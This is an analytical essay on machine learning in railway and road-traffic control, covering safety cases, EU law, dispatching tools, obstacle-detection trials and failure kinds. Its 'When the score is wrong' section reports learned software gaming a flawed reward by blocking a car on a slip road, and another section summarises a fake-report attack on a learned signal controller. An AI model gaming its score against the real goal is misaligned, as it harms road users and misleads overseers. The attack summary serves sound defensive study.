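If nobody can trace a neural network's decisions, engineers can still argue statistically that it is safe, using its measured performance. But Hunter, McDermid and Burton (2024) warn in *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems* that average performance can hide rare kinds of situation in which a system consistently does badly.

This matters because a moving train's camera takes many images of the same object. If a detector misses a person in one image out of 100, and each miss is independent, it will miss the person in five images in a row only once in ten billion times. But if a detector with the same average error rate misses the person because of a dark coat against a dark tunnel wall, it will probably miss them in all five.

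Hunter and colleagues therefore propose a method called SACRED for drawing up an initial safety case and working out which safety measures to track. Their work was motivated by a planned driverless light-rail system in Berlin. The method is more demanding than reporting one accuracy figure and seems more likely to expose a dangerous weakness, but it still depends on someone identifying the rare situations.

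### The safe.trAIn project

The German research project safe.trAIn aims to produce a sound safety case for a driverless regional train in an open environment, where a person or a fallen tree could be on the line. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) shows how part of that safety case would work, using the example of the train's track detector, a neural network that marks each pixel in a camera image as track or not track.

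The method starts from known weaknesses of AI, which the paper calls safety concerns. Engineers turn each concern into goals and then into requirements they can check, and gather evidence that the detector meets them. If the concern were too little snow in the training images, one requirement might set a minimum number of snowy images and another a minimum accuracy on them.

This restores some of the lost traceability, because an assessor could trace a requirement to a data set and a test result, though still not into the network itself. But the argument covers only the concerns it lists, and meeting every requirement would not by itself show that the detector fails less than once in 10⁸ hours. The track detector is also only one of several AI components on the train, so the example is far from a safety case for the whole system.

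*Towards a safe MLOps Process for the Continuous Development and Safety Assurance* (2023), also from the project, proposes a process for keeping the safety evidence up to date while a railway's machine learning continues to be developed. Railways would need something like this to retrain a neural network regularly, because even minor software changes come under the standard's maintenance rules.

### Is the strict standard worth keeping?

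Critics of excluding neural networks can point out that careful engineering of conventional equipment did not prevent the loss of speed restrictions after a restart on the Cambrian Line, or the wiring fault at South Wingfield. If faults in data, requirements and maintenance still get through, it may seem arbitrary to exclude neural networks because they cannot meet a standard that does not guarantee safety.

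The objection is right that an integrity level does not guarantee safety. The level concerns how rigorously engineers build a function, and a function can meet its requirements exactly and still be unsafe because the requirements are incomplete. But the accident record contains only the faults that got through, not those that reviews, tests and proofs removed, so it cannot show whether the process achieves little or a lot.

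Incomplete requirements would also be a bigger problem with a neural network. On the Cambrian Line, investigators could work out what had happened at the restart, and engineers could add a check for it. If a network fails because its training data lacked some situation, the gap is harder to find, since nobody listed what the data had to contain. Adding new examples may correct the error, but engineers then have to check that nothing else has got worse.

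The critics have a stronger case where no conventional program can do the job, such as watching for people on the track. A human driver doing that job has no integrity level, and nobody has shown that drivers miss an obstacle less than once in 10⁸ hours. Requiring SIL 4 of a learned detector could therefore keep out a system safer than the driver. That argument does not apply to an interlocking, because a well-understood conventional system already does the job.

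### What EU law requires

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation amending the EU's AI Act, came into force on 27 July 2026, according to ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force*. Railways and road traffic come under different parts of the Act.

The Act treats rail as a sector with its own safety law. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended text, shows that only a few of the Act's articles apply to high-risk AI in rail products. The detailed duties for high-risk systems do not apply directly, but the Act amended the EU's rail interoperability directive so that lawmakers must take those duties into account when they write future railway rules on AI safety components.

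For now, the railway standards therefore have more practical effect than the AI Act. The standards database nlfnorm.cz lists *EN 50126-2:2017* as harmonised under the directive, so a supplier who follows the standard can presume that a product meets the legal requirements it covers.

The Act lists AI used as a safety component in managing and operating road traffic among its high-risk uses. Suppliers of these stand-alone systems must meet the high-risk duties from 2 December 2027. For AI built into products as a safety component, the duties apply from 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament.

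The amendments also narrowed the meaning of "safety component". An industry summary, SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI*, describes an exemption from the high-risk duties where a failure would not endanger health or safety. It is unclear how this will affect learned traffic signals. A supplier could argue that its optimiser is not a safety component because the conflict monitor ensures safety, though the near-misses in Doha are evidence against that argument.

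## Where has machine learning entered railway operation?

Most machine learning in railway operation is used to advise staff, not to control trains. In German control centres, it helps produce recommendations that dispatchers can accept or reject. But in a Dutch trial in 2025, a neural network detected obstacles and the train slowed or stopped without anyone approving it, although a safety driver was on board.

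The interlocking and train protection stayed in place in both cases, so a bad recommendation could delay trains but should not let them collide. Obstacle detection has no such backup, because neither the interlocking nor train protection can detect a person on the track.

### Putting delayed trains in order

Suppose a regional train is ready to leave a station on time, and a late express will pass through three minutes later. The regional train needs 20 minutes to reach the next place where trains can overtake, the express needs 12, and trains must stay two minutes apart. If the regional train goes first, the express gets stuck behind it and loses 7 minutes. If the regional train waits, it loses 5 minutes. But if its late departure then holds up an oncoming train for 4 minutes on a single-track section, the total loss is 9 minutes, and it would have been better to send the regional train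 first.

Ten trains heading for one bottleneck can pass through it in about 3.6 million orders. *Standardized feature extraction from pairwise conflicts applied to the train rescheduling problem* (2022) classifies rescheduling as NP-complete, which means nobody knows a method that solves every large case quickly. Bad choices can also end in deadlock, where each train blocks another and none can move. An interlocking keeps the trains from colliding but can't always prevent deadlock.

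### Learned hints for an optimiser

DB InfraGO, the Deutsche Bahn company that runs Germany's tracks, has been piloting a dispatching assistant called ADA-PMB since 2020. Zieger and Richta (2025), in *DB InfraGO’s Automated Dispatching Assistant ADA-PMB*, describe a system that is mostly not learned. It takes a snapshot of the traffic and computes the possible routes and speeds for each train. It then has 60 seconds to search for the plan with the least delay at customer stops, taking train priorities into account. In their example, a train has ten possible speed profiles between two main signals, so five such trains would have 100,000 combinations of profiles, not counting the different orders in which they could run.

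If the previous solution no longer fits a train, a model trained on past traffic and recorded solutions predicts a speed profile for that train, which the optimiser uses as a hint about where to search. The optimiser doesn't have to follow the hint, so a bad one mainly wastes computing time. At worst, the software finds no good plan within the minute and makes no recommendation.

Richta (2025), who leads the team, says these hints improve performance by up to about 10 per cent. The team also tested learned predictions of which trains should swap places, but found no significant gain and does not use them.

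Zieger and Richta preferred optimisation to pure machine learning partly because they can check how good its plans are. If the best plan found has 100 minutes of delay, and the optimiser has proved that no plan can have less than 92, then no other plan can cut the delay by more than 8 per cent. ADA-PMB uses a plan only if this figure is at most 10 per cent. A neural network's plans come with no such proof, and Zieger and Richta consider this a serious drawback for a company that must not favour one train operator over another.

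The proof covers only the measure that the optimiser minimises, so a plan can be optimal and still be unfair if the train priorities are unfair. Trackopedia's *DB InfraGO deploys AI-based scheduling assistant ADA-PMB* reports that Germany's Federal Network Agency is responsible for checking the tool's neutrality.

A dispatcher reads each recommendation in a separate window and, if it seems sensible, telephones the signaller, who checks that it is safe and carries it out. Zieger and Richta say that this process keeps staff from using some recommendations, especially when there are many conflicts, which is when the tool should help most. DB InfraGO plans to build the tool into dispatchers' workstations by the end of 2027, so they can forward recommendations without calling. On parts of the Munich–Lindau line that no dispatcher monitors, signallers began using the recommendations directly in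 2025, so one person checks them there instead of two.

Deutsche Bahn's other tool, KI Dispo, relies more on learning. It uses reinforcement learning with a simulation of the network to advise dispatchers at the train operator, who try to protect passengers' connections as well as punctuality. Deutsche Bahn's *KI in der Disposition für eine modernere Bahn* (2024) says that the tool can show the effects of an action up to an hour ahead, and that the dispatcher keeps full authority.

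### How much delay have the tools saved?

At junctions around Frankfurt, staff followed ADA-PMB's advice on the order of merging trains 7,183 times and did not follow it 3,048 times, according to Richta. Trains did about 100 seconds better against the timetable when they ran in the recommended order.

This is Deutsche Bahn's own comparison, and it may overstate the benefit. Dispatchers could have followed the advice mostly in easy cases and ignored it when they knew of a problem that the software didn't account for. The effect also varied widely between locations. Deutsche Bahn had already reported the same 70 per cent acceptance and 100-second gain in early 2024, so the figures probably don't reflect the lines added since. A better test would be to show recommendations only during randomly chosen hours and compare the total delay in those hours with the total delay in the others.

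According to ČeskéNoviny.cz's *Německé dráhy chtějí díky umělé inteligenci zmírnit zpoždění vlaků*, Deutsche Bahn has also claimed that AI prevented 58,000 minutes of delay in 2022 on the S-Bahn (suburban rail) networks of Stuttgart, Munich and the Rhine-Main region. The tool was probably KI Dispo. That is about 159 minutes a day across all three networks. Even if the whole saving had been on Munich's central line, which carries about 900 trains a day, it would have averaged only about 11 seconds per train. The claim also depends on the company's estimate of how late trains would otherwise have been.

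National punctuality figures can't show whether the tools save time, because the tools cover only some lines and could have saved time there while delays grew nationally. The share of long-distance trains running on time fell from 64 per cent in 2023 to about 60 per cent in 2025, according to finanzen.at's *Bahn* (2026), mainly because of worn-out equipment. finanzen.at's *Bahn setzt Expertenkommission für mehr Pünktlichkeit ein* (2026) adds that delays from congestion have risen by 150 per cent in ten years. On such crowded lines, many trains will be late even if they run in the best order.

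### What the Flatland competitions compare

Researchers test learned rescheduling in Flatland, a simplified railway simulator in which trains move across a grid. Mohanty, Nygren and colleagues introduced it in *Flatland-RL* (2020) and concluded from their first experiments that machine learning had potential. The team came from the Swiss railway SBB and AIcrowd, which runs machine-learning competitions. *Flatland Competition 2020* (2021) describes an early contest in which entrants had to bring as many trains as possible to their destinations in the least time.

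*Towards Autonomous Railway Operations* (2026) presents a newer learned method that splits rescheduling into separate kinds of decision, so that learning one interferes less with learning another. The paper reports substantially better coordination and fewer deadlocks than its baselines, which include an earlier learned method and prioritised planning. Prioritised planning is a conventional shortcut that plans trains one at a time, fitting each around those already planned.

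This result does not show that learning would outperform a system like ADA-PMB. The comparison was with prioritised planning, which does not search for the best plan for all trains together and is therefore a weaker baseline than a full optimiser. The simulator also leaves out much of what makes real timetables difficult, and the paper treats reliability and performance on large, real railways as unsolved.

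### Detecting an obstacle in time to stop

Signals and train protection do not stop a train for a fallen tree or a person on the track. To stop in time, a train must detect them from farther away than its stopping distance.

Braakman, Lammers and colleagues (2026), in *Results of automatically stabling a train*, report a trial of this on a Dutch main line shared with ordinary trains. Between June and September 2025, a converted passenger train without passengers made 49 automatic runs between Hengelo and Enschede, covering about 392 km in under 10 hours. The detection worked in five steps:

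1. Two cameras side by side took ten images a second.
2. A neural network marked people, trains, road vehicles and buffer stops in the images.
3. Conventional software tracked each object from image to image and calculated its distance from the difference between the two cameras' views.
4. A second learned model estimated where the track ran, so that the software could work out how close each object was to it.
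5. Rule-based software told the train to stop for anything on the track or within half a metre of it, and to slow down for anything within 1.5 metres.

In tests with a stationary train, the cameras consistently detected people up to 50 metres away, and trains and buffer stops up to 70 metres away. A second set of sensors, including a laser scanner (LiDAR), reached 70 and 90 metres respectively, but the team left it out of the automatic runs because it was less reliable.

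Braakman and colleagues calculated stopping distances assuming a one-second delay and full braking at 1.1 m/s². The last column of the table shows what would happen, under the same assumptions, if the train detected a person 50 metres ahead.

| Speed | Stopping distance | Outcome for a person 50 m ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 20 m | Stops with 30 m to spare |
| 34 km/h | 50 m | Stops with no margin |
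| 40 km/h | 68 m | Hits the person at about 22 km/h |
| 80 km/h | 247 m | Hits the person at about 75 km/h |

The team concludes that the system could handle speeds up to 34 km/h in good visibility. That seems optimistic, because the train was supposed to stop at least 15 metres before an obstacle. To do that for a person first detected at 50 metres, it could go no faster than about 28 km/h. During the trial, the train reached 80 km/h on the open line, where the safety driver still had to watch for people. The team suggests considering a limit of 30 km/h there, which would make journeys much slower.

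### Missed obstacles and false alarms

Early in the trial, the safety driver had to step in as the train approached obstacles. After the team fixed the faults, it reported no missed obstacles. But most of the obstacles were buffer stops or other trains, in daylight and at about 20 km/h. The tests of detecting people used an adult-sized mannequin in a reflective vest, in at least ten runs. Ten runs without a miss would still be consistent with a true miss rate of up to 26 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. We can also infer little from these runs about how well the system would detect a child in dark clothes.

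The neural network missed some distant objects and crowds in a separate check on 600 images. Those images came from the same test campaign as the 8,835 used to train it, so its error rate on a different railway could be higher.

The train braked if the detection system reported a fault or stopped sending data. If the system misses a person, it continues to work normally and reports a clear track, much as the faulty track circuit did at Fort Totten. This is more dangerous because the train would not brake.

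Most false alarms came from people standing behind the safety line on a platform and from trains on the next track in a curve. These alarms often made the train slow down at stations. Designers can reduce them by requiring stronger evidence of an obstacle, but the system is then more likely to miss a real one.

Even very rare errors could disrupt a railway. A detector that processed ten images a second and wrongly reported an obstacle in one image in a million would raise a false alarm about every 28 hours on each train. Tracking objects over several images removes many brief errors, but it doesn't help when a person really is standing near the track but poses no danger.

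### German trials

AutomatedTrain, a German project that ended in September 2026, kept machine learning out of the decision to brake. According to Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *AutomatedTrain* (2025), the project planned no safety-relevant functions based on AI, because of current standards. The system compares what its sensors detect with a digital map and reacts the same way to any unexpected object on the track, without trying to identify it. It therefore can't mistake a person for something harmless, but it may stop for a harmless object. After a stop, a person decides whether the train can continue.

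The project's trains carry LiDAR for detail, radar for use in rain and snow, ultrasonic sensors, and colour and infrared cameras. Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *State-of-the-art environment sensor technology* (2025) says that this combination can "conceptually" meet SIL 1, the lowest of the four safety integrity levels. This claim is about the design, and the project has not yet shown in service that the combination achieves the failure rate SIL 1 requires.

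Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *AutomatedTrain* (2026) describes the project's driverless runs at up to 40 km/h at a Siemens test centre. On the public network around Stuttgart, a driver drove the project's other train while the obstacle detection ran in the background without controlling the train. That train was not authorised to run driverless on the national network, according to Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *Equipping an Electric Multiple Unit with a Sensor-Based Obstacle Detection System* (2026). This evidence is narrower than the claim in Siemens' *AutomatedTrain showcases the future of driverless rail travel* that the project demonstrates fully automated driving "in open rail systems is feasible".

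In 2021, a test train with radar, cameras and LiDAR ran on 23 km of Hamburg's public S21 line, as Digitale Schiene Deutschland reports. In Berlin, Siemens supplied an obstacle detection system for a year of tests in daily S-Bahn service, according to Railway Gazette's *Obstacle detection technology testing on the Berlin S-Bahn*. The partners planned to release some of the data for research, such as training AI models. Railway News' *SBB-Siemens* (2025) describes a similar year-long trial near Zurich, intended to assist train crews.

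Some suppliers claim much longer detection ranges than the Dutch team measured. *41,5 Millionen Euro für fahrerlose Züge*, a paid advertisement, says that Rail Vision's learned system can recognise hazards up to 2,000 metres away, even in poor visibility. That would be far enough to stop a fast train, but judging the system's usefulness at that distance also requires its rates of missed obstacles and false alarms there.

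Sam de Smet, who heads the Belgian supplier OTIV, attributes much of the delay to authorisation and regulation, according to Boursorama's *En crise, le rail allemand veut se rajeunir à l'aide de l'IA* (2026). The Dutch results suggest that faster approval would not be enough, because at a range of 50 metres a train would have to go slowly whatever the rules allowed.

### Predicting faults

Equipment often shows signs of trouble before it fails. A points motor may take longer to move the rails, a damaged wheel may strike the track once per turn, and a photograph may show a crack or a missing bolt. Engineers can write a rule for some of these signs, such as an alarm when the points take six seconds to move instead of four. A learned model can combine many weaker signs, but it should have to outperform the simple rule.

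Each high-speed ICE train has about 1,000 sensors, and software uses their data to find unusual behaviour before a breakdown, according to iDNES.cz's *Moderní vlaky, historické tratě. Německou železnici brzdí sto let stará zařízení*. *KI soll Bahnreisen effizienter und zuverlässiger machen* reports that Alstom offers maintenance staff an AI assistant for finding faults. These product descriptions do not show how many failures the tools prevent. The consultancy BCG, cited by Boursorama, found that railways were struggling to get measurable results from AI.

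Three numbers would make such claims easier to judge. Precision is the share of warnings that are correct, recall is the share of faults that the model warns about, and lead time is the time between the warning and the failure. Suppose 20 sets of points develop a fault in a month, and a model gives 32 warnings, of which 16 are correct. Its precision is 50 per cent and its recall is 80 per cent. If crews can reach the track only at night, a warning two hours before a daytime failure is of little use, even if it is correct.

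Precision is hard to measure in service because staff who replace a part after a warning can't see whether it would have failed. They have to examine the part to find out whether the warning was right. Low precision can lead staff to ignore warnings, as happened with the thousands of weekly alarms in Washington.

In the example, the model misses four faults. If routine inspections find three of them, one goes unnoticed. If the railway stops these inspections because the model seems to work well, all four go unnoticed, even though the model is no worse than before.

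Whether a missed prediction endangers anyone depends on the fault. If points fail to close, the interlocking detects it and keeps the signal red, so the missed prediction causes a delay. A crack in a rail may not interrupt the track circuit until the rail breaks, and a damaged wheel does not affect the interlocking. Cutting inspections is therefore safer for faults that stop trains than for faults that other equipment can't detect.

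Better predictions also help only if the railway has enough staff to do the repairs. Philipp Nagl, the head of DB InfraGO, said in 2026 that points, overhead lines and signal boxes were breaking down faster than staff could repair them, according to finanzen.at. A railway in this position may already know about more faults than it can fix.

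## Which risks would a learned controller add, remove or leave unchanged?

A learned controller would mostly add new ways to cause delay if it only chose signal timings or the order of trains and left the existing protection in place. A learned safety layer would add new ways to cause collisions, but learned perception could also remove some danger because it can detect people and objects that signalling cannot.

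### Does the safety record carry over?

Fifty years of automatic control can support opposite conclusions. The optimistic argument runs:

1. Traffic signals and trains have run for decades without anyone approving each action.
2. Most of their failures caused delay, not deaths.
3. A learned controller is one more automatic controller.
4. Learned controllers can therefore also run infrastructure safely without approval of each action.

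The sceptical argument runs:

1. The systems with this record follow procedures that engineers wrote, within fixed limits, and separate equipment protects against their worst mistakes.
2. A learned controller follows a procedure that nobody wrote, and may lack the limits and the separate protection too.
3. The record is therefore weak evidence about learned controllers.

People disagree about which of these features made automatic control safe. The limits and the separate protection seem to account for much of the safety. SCOOT ran with bad settings at two junctions in Coventry and caused only delay, while the Cambrian Line's software lost its speed restrictions even though it followed written rules. If so, much of the safety record could also apply to a learned optimiser that kept the limits and the protection, but not to a learned interlocking. A sceptic can fairly reply that written procedures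 also prevented many failures, which therefore never appeared in an accident report.

Chen and colleagues come close to the sceptical view. They expect authorities not to trust learned signals until they have assurances about timing standards and safety. They add that experience with learned robots may not carry over to streets, which have changing conditions and many road users, because robots usually work in highly controlled settings with clear objectives and few other agents.

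In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. Interactive complexity means that failures combine in ways nobody foresaw and operators cannot follow, and tight coupling means that there is so little slack that one failure quickly leads to the next. Perrow classed railways as tightly coupled but fairly linear, meaning that their failures mostly follow an understandable sequence.

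A learned signal controller need not make the traffic system more tightly coupled, since cars can still wait at a red light. It could add complexity, especially if neighbouring controllers respond to each other. In simulation, Traffic-R1's junctions send each other messages and take turns to act on them. If a queue grew under such a system, engineers might struggle to tell which junction's decision started it.

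The safety engineer Nancy Leveson argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that software accidents usually come from flawed requirements rather than from code that fails to meet them. She treats safety as enforcing constraints, such as never letting two trains into the same section at once. On her view, a rule-based controller can follow its written rules correctly and still be unsafe. Training a controller adds uncertainty to the requirements themselves, because it replaces part of what was written down with examples and a score.

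### Five kinds of failure

The effect of learning differs between kinds of failure and between the two layers.

| Kind of failure | Risk with a learned optimiser and existing protection | Risk with a learned safety layer |
|---|---|---|
| False sensing | Higher if training left out broken sensors, otherwise unclear | Higher if it replaces simple fail-safe detection |
| Wrong data | Higher from bad training data, perhaps lower from outdated settings | Higher from bad training data |
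| Faulty change | Higher with each retraining, unchanged for wiring | Higher, because engineers cannot fully retest it |
| Unfamiliar conditions | Higher on some road networks, lower on others | Higher for functions with written rules, lower for hazards that existing equipment cannot detect |
| Wrong objective | Higher, because it has more freedom to exploit a flawed score | Higher if training trades safety against delay |

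### False reports and broken sensors

Saleh, Lazos and Abdel-Rahman (2026), in *A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control*, fed false reports to a learned controller in a simulation of a junction in Cologne. The controller received queue lengths and waiting times by radio and chose one of eight conflict-free phases every 10 seconds. An attacker on one approach reported nonexistent cars in that approach's two lanes.

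| What the controller received | Average wait |
|---|---|
| True reports | 5.3 seconds |
| Random numbers of false cars, up to 10 per lane | 9.8 seconds |
| As many false cars as possible, up to 10 per lane | 17.5 seconds |
| As many false cars as possible, up to 20 per lane | 28.4 seconds |
| No reports (fixed-time signals) | 38.9 seconds |

The attacker needed no knowledge of the controller. An attacker who first trained a copy of the controller did about the same damage. With up to 10 false cars per lane, this second attack raised the attacked approach's share of green time from 46 to 66 per cent and average waits on the other three approaches from 3.2 to 14.8 seconds.

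Saleh and colleagues blame the reporting channel rather than the learned procedure. That seems right, because false queue reports would also cause errors in a controller with written rules. In the earlier max-pressure example, the north–south streets had the higher pressure, 8 to 5, and four false cars on the eastbound approach would have reversed the result. But the team did not test the attack on a rule-based adaptive controller, so we can't tell from the experiment whether learning makes the problem better or worse. SCOOT's small timing changes would at least slow the effect of false reports.

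The deceived controller still kept waits shorter than the fixed plan did, except under an attack that raised them to 56.4 seconds. That attack used the controller's internal parameters and ignored the limits on what a roadside attacker could alter. The phases stayed conflict-free in every case, so the harm was limited to delay.

The effect of broken detectors on a learned controller depends on how it was trained. In *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control*, Rodrigues and Azevedo (2019) simulated sensors that failed in bursts. Controllers trained without such failures became very unreliable, and even small changes in their inputs could lead to extremely poor performance. Controllers that had encountered sensor failures in training still clearly outperformed fixed-time and vehicle-actuated signals that had perfect data.

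A track circuit shows a section as occupied when a wire breaks, and a learned replacement would lose that valuable property. Learned software might have detected that a train had disappeared from the detection system at Fort Totten, but a simple rule like BART's would have done so too.

### Bad data and retraining

A learned driving system would not have prevented the loss of speed restrictions on the Cambrian Line, because it would have relied on the same list, which would still have been lost in the restart. Software could learn to notice that long-standing restrictions had disappeared, as the driver did, but a rule comparing today's list with yesterday's would be easier to check.

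Training also prolongs the effects of bad data. Traffic-R1's traffic forecast learns from the previous 30 days, so a detector that miscounted for a week could still distort the plans after technicians had repaired it. But if retraining is cheap, a city may be less likely to run for years on outdated settings.

Accurate records can still mislead a learned controller. Zou and colleagues tested Traffic-R1 on 200 descriptions of incidents and treated traffic managers' recorded actions as the right answers. After a crash in an eastbound lane, the recorded action gave green to east–west traffic. When vehicles had spun out in a westbound lane, it gave green to north–south traffic. Both actions may have been right for reasons missing from the descriptions, but records like these would not include those reasons for software to learn from. The team had a simulator and two experts check each answer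 in the training examples, which should catch bad answers but not situations missing from the examples.

Retraining is itself a change that can go wrong. Saleh and colleagues trained five more controllers in the same way, changing only the random starting point. With true reports, their average wait was about 5.4 seconds, almost the same as the original's. With up to 10 false cars per lane, their average waits ranged from 10.0 to 13.3 seconds, compared with 15.4 for the original. All six would have passed an acceptance test in normal traffic, which would not have shown that the worst controller's wait under attack was more than 50 per cent longer than the best's.

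A city can limit this risk by retraining rarely and testing each version with faults as well as normal traffic. That would not be enough in a safety layer, because the thousands of years of testing needed for SIL 4 would start again with each version. Wiring mistakes, as at South Wingfield, would remain as likely as before.

### Crashes, closures and other surprises

In *Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control under Incidents*, Nguyen, Azevedo and colleagues (2025) blocked lanes at random in simulated road networks where drivers slowed down, changed lanes and looked for other routes. They tested four learned controllers against rules that included fixed timing, max-pressure and a "greedy" rule, which gives green to the movements with the most approaching vehicles. The table compares the best learned controller with the best rule by average travel time in seconds.

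| Network | Rules, normal traffic | Learned, normal traffic | Rules, lanes blocked | Learned, lanes blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, 16 junctions | 145 | 146 | 161 | 187 |
| Cologne, 3 junctions | 76 | 88 | 117 | 127 |
| Cologne, 8 junctions | 85 | 86 | 93 | 102 |
| Ingolstadt, 21 junctions | 295 | 243 | 309 | 263 |

On three of these four networks, the best rule beat the best learned controller with or without blocked lanes, although Nguyen and colleagues write that learned methods generally do better in normal traffic. On the fourth, Ingolstadt, the learned controller did better and kept most of its advantage when lanes were blocked. The comparison on a fifth network is unreliable because the paper lists the greedy rule twice with different results.

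The comparison presents both rule-based and learned control favorably. It uses the best rule for each network, but that rule differed between networks, and a city would have to choose one in advance. The learned results come from the best stretch of each controller's training, and the controllers in the last column had trained with blocked lanes.

Training a learned controller on unexpected events does not reliably prepare it for them. Nguyen and colleagues found that training with blocked lanes improved later performance only when the controller had information about the incident. Kwesiga and colleagues got better results from varied training, but they varied traffic demand and left the road open.

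### What learned perception could catch

The best case for learning is in detecting people on the track, because signalling cannot detect them and engineers have no good written rule for doing so. The benefit depends on whether the detector assists or replaces the driver. Suppose a driver notices 90 of 100 hazards in time and a detector notices 80. If the detector replaces the driver, the number missed rises from 10 to 20. If they work together and their misses are independent, it falls to 2. If they tend to miss the same people, such as those in the dark, it might fall only to 8, and a driver who relies on the detector may start to miss more.

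Designers can also restrict what a detector may do. If it can only signal the train to slow down or stop, and can never authorize it to proceed, a false alarm delays the train and a missed detection leaves it no less protected than it would be without the detector. Learned perception is therefore much easier to justify as an extra check than as a replacement for existing protection.

### When the score is wrong

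A learned controller optimizes the score its designers chose, which may not measure what they wanted. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) describes a simulation in which learned software drove some of the cars merging onto a motorway. The designers wanted short journeys but scored the software on the average speed of all cars. The software learned to stop a car on the slip road for good, blocking the cars behind it while motorway traffic flowed freely.

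Holding a few cars back can raise the average speed. If 20 cars merge and all slow to 70 km/h, the average is 70 km/h. If two cars stay stopped on the slip road and never arrive, while the other 18 drive at 100 km/h, the average is 90 km/h.

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) tested nine flawed scores in four simulated settings, including merging traffic, and found that more capable agents often did better on the flawed score and worse on the real goal. The traffic experiments in both papers controlled vehicles, not signals. In the nearest equivalent for signals, which is milder, Kwesiga and colleagues' controller neglected little-used left turns.

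Hand-written optimisers have wrong objectives too. SCOOT's performance index, for example, ignores pedestrians' waiting time. But SCOOT can shift a signal change by only a few seconds at a time, and its phases run in a fixed order. A learned controller that can choose any phase has more ways to improve its score at the expense of something the score leaves out, so limits on how long anyone can wait matter more.

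In a safety layer, a learned controller could add a risk if its training score lets it trade collisions for shorter delays. If training subtracts one point for each minute of delay and a million points for a collision, a procedure that saves two million minutes and causes one collision earns a better score than one that does neither. An interlocking enforces a constraint, in Leveson's sense, that no saving in delay can override.

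### How much do the trials prove?

Ten junctions running for six weeks, as in the Traffic-R1 trial, give 10,080 junction-hours. If no serious incident occurred, the formula for failure-free testing puts the 95 per cent upper limit on the serious incident rate at about 3 per 10,000 junction-hours. A rate as high as 2.6 a year at each junction would therefore still be consistent with the trial.

The trial used less learned control than this, because Traffic-R1 alternated weekly with manual control and the team recorded results only from 4 p.m. to 7.30 p.m. on weekdays.

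| Hours counted | Junction-hours | Highest incident rate not ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| All six weeks | 10,080 | 1 per 3,400 hours |
| Traffic-R1's three weeks | 5,040 | 1 per 1,700 hours |
| Recorded evening peaks in those weeks | At most 525 | 1 per 175 hours |

If the 65,000 junctions that Transport for NSW claims for SCATS all ran throughout a year, they would total about 570 million junction-hours, more than 50,000 times as many as in the first row. If serious incidents occurred at the upper limit of the rate for that row, these junctions would have about 170,000 a year.

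These limits assume that the incident rate is constant, that the ten junctions are typical, and that someone would have recorded any serious incident. Zou and colleagues measured queues and staff time, not crashes. Experts also approved the routine plans, so even the smaller totals overstate how much learned control has operated without approval. SCATS has run for far more hours, but they don't give a failure rate either, because there is no matching worldwide count of incidents.

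Larger trials could answer the question fairly quickly. To rule out a rate of one serious incident per 100 junction-years, a learned controller would need to run for about 300 junction-years without a serious incident. A trial at a thousand junctions could reach that total in under four months, if incidents at different junctions were independent.

### The same mistake in many cities

Junctions that share a model can fail for the same reason. Zou and colleagues present Traffic-R1 as one model that can work at any junction without further training. That would make it cheaper to install, but any defect would spread to every city that used it. Hand-written software has this problem too. SCOOT's core is the same everywhere, and on the railways, a single fault in how software handled time disrupted services in several countries.

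Suppose 50 cities each have a 2 per cent chance per year of a serious failure in their signal software. If the failures are independent, about one city has a failure each year, and the supplier can send its specialists there. If all 50 share one defect with the same trigger, nothing happens in most years, but about once in 50 years the software fails in every city on the same day. The average number of failures is the same, but the supplier would have too few specialists, as the railway did in Britain in 2019.

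Training a separate controller for each city would help less than it seems. All six of Saleh and colleagues' controllers responded badly to the same false reports, probably because they had the same inputs, design and training method. A backup that works differently, such as a fixed plan stored at the junction, is more likely to keep working when the learned controller fails.

Retraining could also be the common trigger for failures in many cities if a supplier sent a new version to all of them overnight. Suppliers can instead update a few junctions first, keep the old version ready to restore, and run the new one in the background to see where its choices differ. Staggering updates loosens the coupling that Perrow warned about. It gives less protection against a defect that appears only in conditions the first junctions do not encounter, such as heavy snow, because every city may have the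 new version before those conditions occur.
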